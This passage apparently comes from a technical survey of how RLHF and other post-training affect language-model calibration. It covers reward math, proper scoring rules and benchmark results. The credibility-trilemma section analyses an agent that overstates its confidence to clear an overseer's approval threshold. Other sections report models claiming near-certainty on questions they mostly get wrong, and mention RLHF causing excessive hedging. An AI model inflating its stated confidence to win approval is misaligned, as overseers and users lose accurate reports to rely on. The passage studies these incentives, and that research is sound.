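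The formula describes training run to completion, but developers often stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at a chosen divergence, so a published β may be a poor guide to how far a model has moved. Some developers leave the penalty out, and then nothing in the objective keeps the confidence in A below 100%.

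### When a temperature can undo the damage

Raters may tend to like answers that the starting model already found probable, since both reflect what people commonly write. Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the old probability, r(y) = a + c ln π₀(y), with c above zero. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

This is exactly the starting model at a temperature of β/(β + c). With β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the exponent is 6, which turns 60% into 92%, and setting the trained model's temperature to 6 brings back the 60%. The constant a cancels, so it can differ between prompts, but c has to be the same for all of them. Raising the temperature fully reverses this kind of damage, which is consistent with what Anthropic researchers reported in 2022, that raising the temperature largely restored an RLHF model's calibration. The equivalence holds for the probabilities of whole answers.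 Software applies temperature to one token at a time, which is equivalent only if the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test.

The right-or-wrong reward in the earlier example rises with the probability rather than its logarithm, so a single temperature only partly undoes its effect on calibration. Returning the 60% questions to 60% confidence requires a temperature of about 5.9. If the starting model was also 90% confident on some other questions, and right on 90% of them, training raises that confidence to 99.996%, and the same temperature lowers it to 85% instead of 90%.

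Rewards for something unrelated to the old probabilities do more damage. If B sounds more authoritative than A and gets a reward 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.1 the probability of A drops from 60% to 36%. No temperature can restore the 60%, because changing the temperature never changes which answer is most likely. A single temperature also fails if c is larger for medical questions than for trivia, because each topic then needs its own.

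A reward can also destroy information. Suppose the starting model is 90% sure on one type of question, where all answers earn the same reward, and 60% sure on another, where the favoured answer scores 0.18 higher. After training, the model is 90% sure on both types, but it is right on 90% of the first and only 60% of the second. Rescaling its confidence cannot separate the two types again.

### How one number can reward honest confidence

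So far the reward has scored only the answer. If the model also states a confidence q, and a checker knows the truth, the reward can score both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use "correct minus squared error". Writing o = 1 for a right answer and o = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is o − (q − o)². If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

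The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

An honest model's expected reward is p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model could keep its squared error at zero by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but it would then earn 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, the same honest answer would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the deliberately wrong answer would earn. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule can create the right incentives, provided that correctness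 carries enough weight. This condition applies to squared error too. If a right answer were worth half a point, an honest 40% answer would earn −0.04, again less than a deliberately wrong one.

So a single number given to one answer at a time can reward a property of many answers. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because squared error, unlike expected calibration error (ECE), is a plain average over answers. A low ECE isn't enough to maximize the reward. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of questions that it gets right 90% and 30% of the time. Stating 60% on all of them gives an ECE of zero and an average reward of 0.36, but stating 90% on the first group and 30% on the second raises the average reward to 0.45.

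The choice of squared error matters because penalizing absolute error can reward overconfidence. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) suggests, without training a model on it, a reward that subtracts |q − o|, where q is the model's probability for its chosen option and o is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Sahoo notes that this reward is highest when confidence matches the outcome, but the model has to choose q before it knows the outcome. If the option has probability p of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q, so the best choice is 100% confidence whenever p is above one half.

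| Confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time | Average of "correct minus squared error" (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% | **0.36** | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.20 | **0.40** |

A developer who adopted the absolute penalty to protect calibration would be training the model to claim certainty.

Scoring stated confidence by squared error doesn't keep token confidence calibrated. In the example with A and B, an honest model earns 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. The gap of 0.20 is the same as under the plain right-or-wrong reward, so at β = 0.1 the output layer still moves to 92% while the text correctly says 60%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having the model write several answers, each with its own confidence, and scoring them together, for example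 tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. Because the text now contains the distribution, a reward for a single text can depend on it. Under their formula, "A 60%, B 40%" earns 0.76 on average and "A 100%, B 0%" earns 0.60.

The KL penalty can also keep a model from stating its confidence honestly. Suppose the starting model outputs "90%" nine times in ten and "60%" once in ten, and the correct confidence is 60%. Answering "60%" earns only 0.09 more reward, so at β = 0.1 the trained model does so just 21% of the time. At β = 0.01 it does so almost always. Damani and colleagues trained without the penalty.

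### Why knowing the truth is not enough in pairwise comparisons

All of this requires someone to know whether each answer is right. When the correct answers are known and the possible answers form a fixed list, reinforcement learning isn't necessary. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) apply proper scoring rules directly to the model's probabilities, which they say leads to the same optimum with less noise.

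Raters in RLHF usually compare answers, and that loses information even if they check every fact. Suppose two responses both give answer A, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, and A is right on 60% of such questions. A rater who looks up the truth sensibly prefers the more confident response when A is right and the less confident one when it's wrong, so the 90% response wins 60% of the comparisons. If the reward model can't predict when A is right, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the 90% response a reward ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the calibrated 60% response. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the 90% response relative to the 60% one by 58.

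The raters in this example made no mistakes and had no bias toward a confident tone. As with the dangerous dosage and the typo in the previous section, the raters' choices don't show how much better one response is, so a confident error counts no more than a correct answer given with too little confidence. This creates the same incentive as absolute error, which favours the higher confidence whenever p is above one half. If the raters instead scored each response by squared error, and the reward model learned the average score, a single-number reward would favour 60%.

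### The credibility trilemma

Even a reward that contains the squared error can produce overconfidence if something else in it depends on the stated confidence. Lovén and colleagues study an agent that states a confidence q before acting and an overseer who approves the action with probability g(q). Leaving out constants, the agent's average payoff is

$$V(q) = -w_C\,(q-p)^2 + w_A\, g(q)\, R$$

where R is the value of the task and the two weights set the importance of calibration and of acting without human approval. Their trilemma is that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always state its true chance of success and always get approval, if some of the most useful actions fall below the overseer's standard. This much is nearly immediate. If approval requires 70%, an honest 60% doesn't pass.

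With a sharp threshold t, an agent gains by overstating its confidence whenever the benefit from approval, w_A R, exceeds the calibration penalty, w_C(t − p)². If the agent is 60% confident and the threshold is 70%, the penalty is only 0.01 times the calibration weight, so even a small benefit from approval outweighs it, and the agent states exactly 70%. Lovén and colleagues also prove that adding a smooth function of the stated confidence to a strictly proper scoring rule stops it from being strictly proper, unless the function is constant. Adding a bonus of 0.1q to the squared-error reward, where q is the stated confidence, moves the best statement from 60% to 65%. A developer who adds a calibration term to a reward model that slightly favours confidence should therefore expect some overconfidence, though a heavier calibration term reduces it.

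Separate propositions cover methods already in use. RLHF learns its reward from comparisons, the reward implicit in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a ratio of the model's own probabilities, and Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Lovén and colleagues argue that none of these three objectives contains a proper scoring rule, so no term penalizes inflated confidence. If the reward also rises with confidence, the best confidence to state is higher than the true one. They don't count this as the trilemma, which they say begins only when a developer adds a calibration term. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't explain why RLHF might damage calibration.

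Safe RLHF scores answers with two numbers instead of one, but neither measures calibration, so a model can score well on both while its confidence is wrong.

How far the propositions reach depends on several assumptions:

- **The reward favours confidence.** Lovén and colleagues cite evidence for this but accept that the result would lose its force if raters preferred calibrated answers. The absence of a scoring rule from the formula doesn't settle the matter, because a learned reward could still contain a penalty for confident errors.
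- **The KL penalty doesn't protect stated confidence.** They write that it limits changes in the model's output and not the accuracy of its reports, but a stated confidence is part of the output. If the starting model says "60%" and "90%" equally often and the second earns 0.1 more, then at β = 0.1 it rises to 73% of statements and not to 100%. Their own discussion concedes that a strong penalty towards a calibrated model limits the damage. If the developer then takes the trained model as the new starting point and repeats the process, the share rises to 88%.
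- **Calibration means the true probability on every single question.** Under the usual definition the impossibility disappears. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 60% on the rest can state 75% on all of them, pass a 70% threshold every time and have an ECE of zero. Lovén and colleagues reply that such statements are useless to an overseer who has to decide case by case. They are right about that, but most published measurements use the weaker definition.
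- **There is an approval step, the agent knows its own chances, and training reaches the optimum.** An ordinary chat has no overseer with a threshold. Lovén and colleagues describe their claims about training methods as arguments about incentives and not as proofs of what training will do.

Their experiment tests the payoff more than RLHF. They sampled up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and used the known correct answers to select the one with the best combination of squared error and approval bonus. They measured confidence as an average of token probabilities, because in an earlier run the model had stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers. With the bonus weighted at four times the calibration term, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. With no bonus, choosing among 32 answers instead of taking the first improved the Brier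 score by 50%. Two other open models showed the same pattern. These results confirm that the arithmetic holds for real answers, but they can't show that human ratings contain such a bonus, because the experiment built the bonus into its selection rule.

One proposed remedy is to have one component choose the action and a second, scored only on squared error, state the confidence. Each component still receives a single number as its reward. But the second has to estimate the first one's chances of success, and if those estimates are noisy, some actions that should have failed the threshold will pass.

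### Telling the three explanations apart

The theory makes it possible to separate three explanations for lost calibration by what would repair it.

If optimisation has only sharpened the probabilities, calibration should get worse with more optimisation, even when the reward checks truth perfectly. A single temperature fitted on held-out questions should then restore most of the calibration, and AUROC should hardly change because the confidences keep their order.

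If the reward lacks information, adjusting the temperature may still leave large calibration errors, and splitting the reward into more scores of the same kind won't help. Scoring the model's stated probabilities against known answers with a proper scoring rule should help, even if the reward is a scalar.

A single reward per answer can cover honest confidence on each question, but not a limit on ECE, because ECE is defined only for a set of answers. Sahoo proposes that training may not raise ECE by more than a set amount. A developer would enforce this limit by measuring ECE on a separate set of questions at each checkpoint. The developer would also have to track AUROC, because a model can satisfy the limit by giving the same confidence for every answer.

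## What developers and benchmarks have reported, from GPT-4 to 2026

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The post-trained model's plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

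The plots count all four options, not only the model's choice, so an ECE computed from them can understate how overconfident the model is in its preferred answer. Suppose a model puts 97% on its preferred answer and 1% on each of the others, and the preferred answer is right 70% of the time. The 97% is then 27 percentage points too high. The other answers are each right 10% of the time, so each 1% is 9 points too low. The average gap over the four options is (27 + 9 + 9 + 9)/4 = 13.5 points, half the overconfidence in the preferred answer. If OpenAI computed its ECE of 0.074 over the plotted options, and the error came from overconfidence of this kind, the model was about 15 points too confident in its preferred answer.

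### What held up while calibration fell

OpenAI also ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4 before and after post-training. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, but these changes amount to four of 30 questions and eight of 60, respectively.

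Post-training greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers a true statement to false but familiar-sounding ones. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI notes that it did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from this test, so some of the gain could come from the model having seen them.

Accuracy held steady or improved, so the drop in calibration was not part of a general decline. A rater can see whether a single answer is right but can't judge calibration from it, so this pattern fits the idea that the reward leaves calibration out. It fits simple sharpening of the probabilities equally well, because sharpening doesn't change which option is most likely.

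However, OpenAI did not show that accuracy stayed level on the same questions where calibration fell. The accuracy and calibration figures come from different questions and different ways of answering. In the exams, GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, whereas the calibration plots use the probabilities the model assigned to the letters. OpenAI's headline MMLU score for GPT-4, 86.4%, is the base model's score.

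The plots also cover only token confidence, not the confidence that users see in the text. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI warns that RLHF can make a model overly cautious on harmless requests, to the point of "excessively hedging". The same model could therefore assign overconfident token probabilities and still hedge too much in its text.

OpenAI attributes GPT-4's loss of calibration to "post-training" as a whole. It published no calibration measurement taken after instruction tuning but before reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning combined human feedback with rule-based rewards for safety. OpenAI withheld details of its data and training method, citing competition and safety. The caption to the calibration plots doesn't include the size of the MMLU subset or how OpenAI chose it, and OpenAI included no test with the plots of whether changing the temperature would restore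 calibration.

### A temperature of 2.5

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had tried that repair a year earlier in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. As "a quick experiment", they also tested a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, following the same recipe as Bai and colleagues. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

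According to the theory in the previous section, if training has raised the base model's probabilities to the power of 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses the change. Such training turns a 60–40 choice into 73–27 and a 90–10 choice into 99.6–0.4, and the higher temperature restores the original probabilities. The same temperature worked for all three tests, which suggests that training had sharpened the model about equally on each.

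Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by the result, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also noted a parallel in the earlier Anthropic work, where RLHF models scored on a gender bias test much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both observations support sharpening as the main explanation for this model.

Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that a change of temperature can't repair. The warning matters today because their result describes one training recipe from 2022. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4's calibration loss a temperature change would have repaired. The result also concerns only token confidence. When someone asks a model how sure it is, the model writes a number in its answer, and rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D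 doesn't make that number accurate.

The ECE figures from the two companies aren't comparable either. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration curves from all the options, as OpenAI did, but compute ECE from the most likely option alone, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. As the example above shows, using only the most likely option can double a model's ECE.

### How calibrated the base models were

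The before-and-after comparison also depends on how well calibrated the base model was. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and that calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But the prompt had to list lettered options before the model chose, because otherwise the model would have to split its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

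When Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in MMLU with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model avoided the new option, and showing it as many as twenty examples didn't help. They also asked models whether their own answers were true. Without examples, the resulting probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

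They also added an output to the model and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right. After training on trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated on other trivia questions but often poor on different tasks. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, lowered it to 0.108.

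GPT-4's ECE of 0.007 before post-training was measured in the format that suits base models best. It is good evidence that pre-training can produce calibrated probabilities, but weak evidence that the base model was calibrated in general. Developers need more than one test and more than one format to learn how post-training affects calibration.

### Nine model families without a calibration figure

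Later developers mostly didn't publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They found no calibration results, although the documents cover dozens of tests of ability and safety. They cite the GPT-4 report as a notable earlier exception.

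They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. They consulted the Claude card in May 2026, so the review doesn't show what developers put into system cards later that year. It also covers only what developers publish. A company may measure calibration without publishing the results, and a model with no published figure may be calibrated well or badly.

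Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the lack of calibration scores to convention. Most benchmarks in these reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so a developer would only have to record the model's confidence as well and add a column to the results table. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. They accept that the problem is harder for long free-form answers, because neither "correct" nor "confidence" has an agreed definition there.

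Companies that sell access to a finished model usually don't release the base version, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison, but they can still ask the finished model how sure it is and check its answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely published figures of this kind come from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. It has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects, with multiple-choice or short answers that a program can grade. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), kept the aim of measuring models at the frontier of human knowledge.

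Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy but also gives a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left(\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never lower than ECE on the same bins. A calibration error of 50% on this exam differs from GPT-4's 0.074 on MMLU in the measure used, the kind of confidence and the difficulty of the questions.

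Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested four of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Because o3's error on the exam was far lower than that of earlier models, they wanted to know whether o3 was really better at estimating its own accuracy. They asked each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. For comparison, they repeated the test on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that these models almost always solve.

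| Model | Exam: accuracy | Exam: stated confidence | Exam: calibration error | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: stated confidence | GSM8K: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3-mini (text only on the exam) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |

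The models' calibration ranking almost reverses between the two tests. On the hard exam o1 has the worst calibration and o3 the best, while on the easy problems o3 has by far the worst. Because o1 reported near-certainty on both, its calibration error was small on the easy problems, where 96% of its answers were right, and very large on the hard exam, where 8% were.

### Why a very hard test inflates the error

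If a model states the same confidence on every question, its calibration error is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. A model that always claims 90% has an error of 5 points on a test where it scores 95% and 70 points on a test where it scores 20%, even though the model is the same. The published errors for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini are all within about three points of the model's average confidence minus its accuracy, so they mostly measure average overconfidence.

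On a test where every model does badly, a model can also lower its error by stating lower confidence. If o3 had stated 20% on every question, its error would have been close to zero. Han and colleagues tested for a similar effect by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0% and 100%. For o3, the random numbers gave an error of 36%, which was not significantly different from the 34% its own statements gave. The other three models' own statements gave significantly larger errors than random numbers did. Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy in o3's calibration curve, and its stated confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range. Its better score came from that spread and does not show that o3 knew which of its answers were right.

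All four models adjusted somewhat for difficulty, stating lower average confidence on the exam than on GSM8K. For o3, the average was 84% on GSM8K and 55% on the exam. The figures also depend on the prompt. When Han and colleagues also asked for a reason for the confidence, o3 gave none, but its very low confidences on GSM8K disappeared and its error there fell from 24% to 9%.

Selecting questions for their difficulty can further inflate measured calibration error, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model answers a hundred questions with 60% confidence and gets sixty right. It will have 60% confidence and 0% accuracy on a new test made up of the forty it got wrong. A newer model with some of the same weaknesses will show part of this effect. How much this matters for Humanity's Last Exam depends on how many of its questions models of the time tended to get wrong.

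Mistakes in the answer key also increase the measured calibration error. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, a finding that the exam's team partially replicated. If the share were that high, a model that answered all of these questions correctly and with full confidence would score about 70% on them and show a calibration error of about 30 points.

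A model that reports 93% confidence on questions it gets right 8% of the time is still overconfident. A well-calibrated model can give a confidence of 10% on questions far beyond its ability. The exam reveals real overconfidence that an easy test would miss, but its results don't show how far a user should trust the same model on ordinary questions.

### The figures for early 2026

Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026, which the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces, include newer models. The last two columns below are calculations from each model's accuracy. One gives the error of a model that claims 100% on every answer, which is 100% minus the accuracy. The other gives the error from confidences drawn at random, which for an accuracy of a is

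$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)^2}$$

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% | 39% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% | 51% |
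| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% | 53% |

All six models did worse than random numbers would have. If anything, the formula understates how much worse, because it gives random baselines of 41% for o3 and 51% for o1, while Han and colleagues measured 36% and 45%. The leaderboard's scoring code therefore seems to differ in some detail from the plain definition.

From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration error on the exam fell from 83% to 50%, but better answers alone can account for the improvement. Accuracy rose by 38 points, and a model with o1's average confidence of 93% and Gemini's accuracy would have a gap of 47 points between confidence and accuracy. Gemini's error is close to what it would be if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro have similar errors with lower accuracy, and each error is about 20 points below what constant 100% confidence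 would produce. They must have stated lower confidence on average, roughly 80% at most, though this is still more than twice their accuracy.

GPT-OSS, one of the nine families in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review, appears in a separate list for text-only questions. Its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, got 15.5% right with a calibration error of 76%, so it was severely overconfident on this outside test. According to the review, its developer had published no calibration result.

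These figures describe finished models, so we can't tell from them whether post-training caused the overconfidence. A base model might also claim 90% confidence on questions it can't answer, if it learned from text whose writers sound sure of themselves. To find the cause, researchers have to test the base and post-trained versions of the same model on the same questions, which outside researchers can do when a developer releases both.

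## Comparisons of released models with their base versions

Several developers of open models publish both the base version and the post-trained version, so outsiders can ask both the same questions and compare their calibration. These tests make the same comparison that OpenAI made for GPT-4, but on models that anyone can inspect. They can show that a post-trained model is worse calibrated than its base model, but not why. Developers have usually added instruction tuning, one or more kinds of preference training or reinforcement learning, new data and a fixed conversation format, and any of these could explain the difference.

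### Answers and formats

In an early comparison, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters against their post-trained versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU. Every post-trained model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. Among the larger models, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

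The base models were well calibrated only when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples they were underconfident, because they gave much of their probability to replies that didn't begin with an answer letter. Five examples fixed this. The post-trained models already tended to reply with a letter, and they were overconfident with or without examples.

He and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of a reply into two factors:

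$$P(\text{reply}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times P(\text{format})$$

Suppose a base model starts its reply to a four-option question with an answer letter 40% of the time, and when it does, the letter is B 70% of the time. The token probability of B is then 28%, although the model's confidence in B relative to the other options is 70%. Ideally, post-training would make the model start with a letter more often without changing the 70%.

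To test whether this is possible, they trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on the simple task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates. The options had the form "(A)", so the opening bracket stood for the format and the letter for the answer. When the training loss counted only the bracket, the model's accuracy and ECE on MMLU without examples were about the same as the base model's with examples. When the loss counted the letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU, although the experiment involved no human preferences or reward model. The loss on the letter was a proper scoring rule, but it applied only to duplicate questions, and nothing in the training protected calibration on other tasks. The method doesn't extend easily to ordinary conversation, where no bracket separates the format from the answer.

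### The chat template

Users interact with a post-trained model through a chat template, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. Base models have no such template, so most earlier comparisons changed both the training and the template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by also testing the post-trained models without the template. The table gives the ECE of token confidence on MMLU.

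| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training added 13 percentage points to the calibration error and the template added almost 3 more, though accuracy rose for every model. The increase in error ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma, so the result depends heavily on what the developer did in post-training.

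These figures shouldn't be compared with GPT-4's 0.074. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they count all four options, as OpenAI did, but their numbers don't fit that description. The smaller Gemma got 58% right with the template. If it had been certain of every answer it chose, its ECE would have been 0.42 counting only the chosen answers and 0.21 counting all four options. The published figure is 0.42, so it probably covers only the chosen answers. It also means the model was close to certain of nearly every answer it chose.

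### Counting meanings instead of tokens

A model writing free text splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured semantic calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, whether as "Paris" or "It's Paris", the confidence is 70%.

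The study included more than 650 evaluations on four sets of mathematics and factual questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The loss of calibration therefore also occurs outside multiple-choice questions with answers A to D.

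Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation for the base models' calibration. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could then predict text better by giving its top answer to those questions a slightly lower probability, and pre-training should find such an easy improvement. But the model writes one token at a time, so it can only make this adjustment if it can predict, before the first word, how its answers would divide between meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left. They support the other steps, that training finds the improvements and that a model can carry them out, with proofs of weaker claims and with experiments.

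If the explanation is right, calibration should fail where a model can't predict its own answer. It did fail when base models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems. They became underconfident because, on simple problems, the most common answer was almost always right but many samples gave a different one. Models that reason at length before answering may therefore have no good calibration for post-training to damage.

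The same paper compares three released versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory because the loss functions for the first two are proper scoring rules, while the DPO loss is not. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and the DPO stage also introduced new data.

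Post-training can also make answers depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and reports that rephrasing a question changed the chat model's answers more. The base model was already well calibrated on single phrasings, so combining its answers to several paraphrases didn't improve its calibration much.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

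If the base model is well calibrated, researchers can use it to correct the post-trained one. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, He and colleagues used five questions per task to choose the temperature that brought the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This was the only method they tested that improved calibration on every task. The fixed temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues had used in 2022 also did well, but the best temperature varied between tasks.

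*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), which also fits a temperature to the base model's probabilities without using any correct answers. The paper tests DACA on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi models, fitting a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The table gives the average ECE.

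| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature fitted to known answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% | 25.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% | 16.77% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% | 27.15% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% | 11.23% |

DACA did about as well as a temperature fitted to known answers, partly because few such answers were available for each subject. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 7% on 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins.

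DACA leaves out every question on which the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the base model gives A 50%, B 20% and the other two options 15% each, while the post-trained model gives B 94% and each of the others 2%. Matching the base model would mean lowering B to 20%. But a temperature can't change which option is most likely, so B can't fall below 25%, and the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives every option 25%. Questions like this push the fitted temperature up and make the model underconfident everywhere else. (Luo and colleagues claim that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the other model's choice less than an even share. This isn't always so. If the base model's favourite is the post-trained model's close second choice, the best temperature can be finite.)

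The base model's confidence is also a flawed target, because it describes the base model's own answers and post-training usually improves accuracy. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of questions, and on these the base model is right 25% of the time and the post-trained model 45%. A post-trained model that copied the base model's confidence would be 20 points underconfident on those questions, which would add 4 points to its overall ECE even if the base model were perfectly calibrated.

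Base models can also correct the calibration of post-trained models that weren't built from them. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues corrected OpenAI's GPT-4o with three small base models from other companies. Its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Developers can also ask the model how sure it is, instead of correcting its token confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for models trained with RLHF, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's probabilities. The advantage was weaker for the first Claude model and for Llama-2-70B-Chat. The team estimated the probabilities from ten sampled answers rather than reading them from the output layer, so the estimates could only be multiples of 10%.

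More recent results limit this finding. In Luo and colleagues' tests on MMLU, stated confidence was worse calibrated than uncorrected token confidence for three of the four models in the table. Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' prompt with five open models and got an average ECE of 0.43 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token confidence. Token confidence was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones when they read the token probability after the bare question (AUROC 0.57 against 0.70), but better when they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer (0.76).

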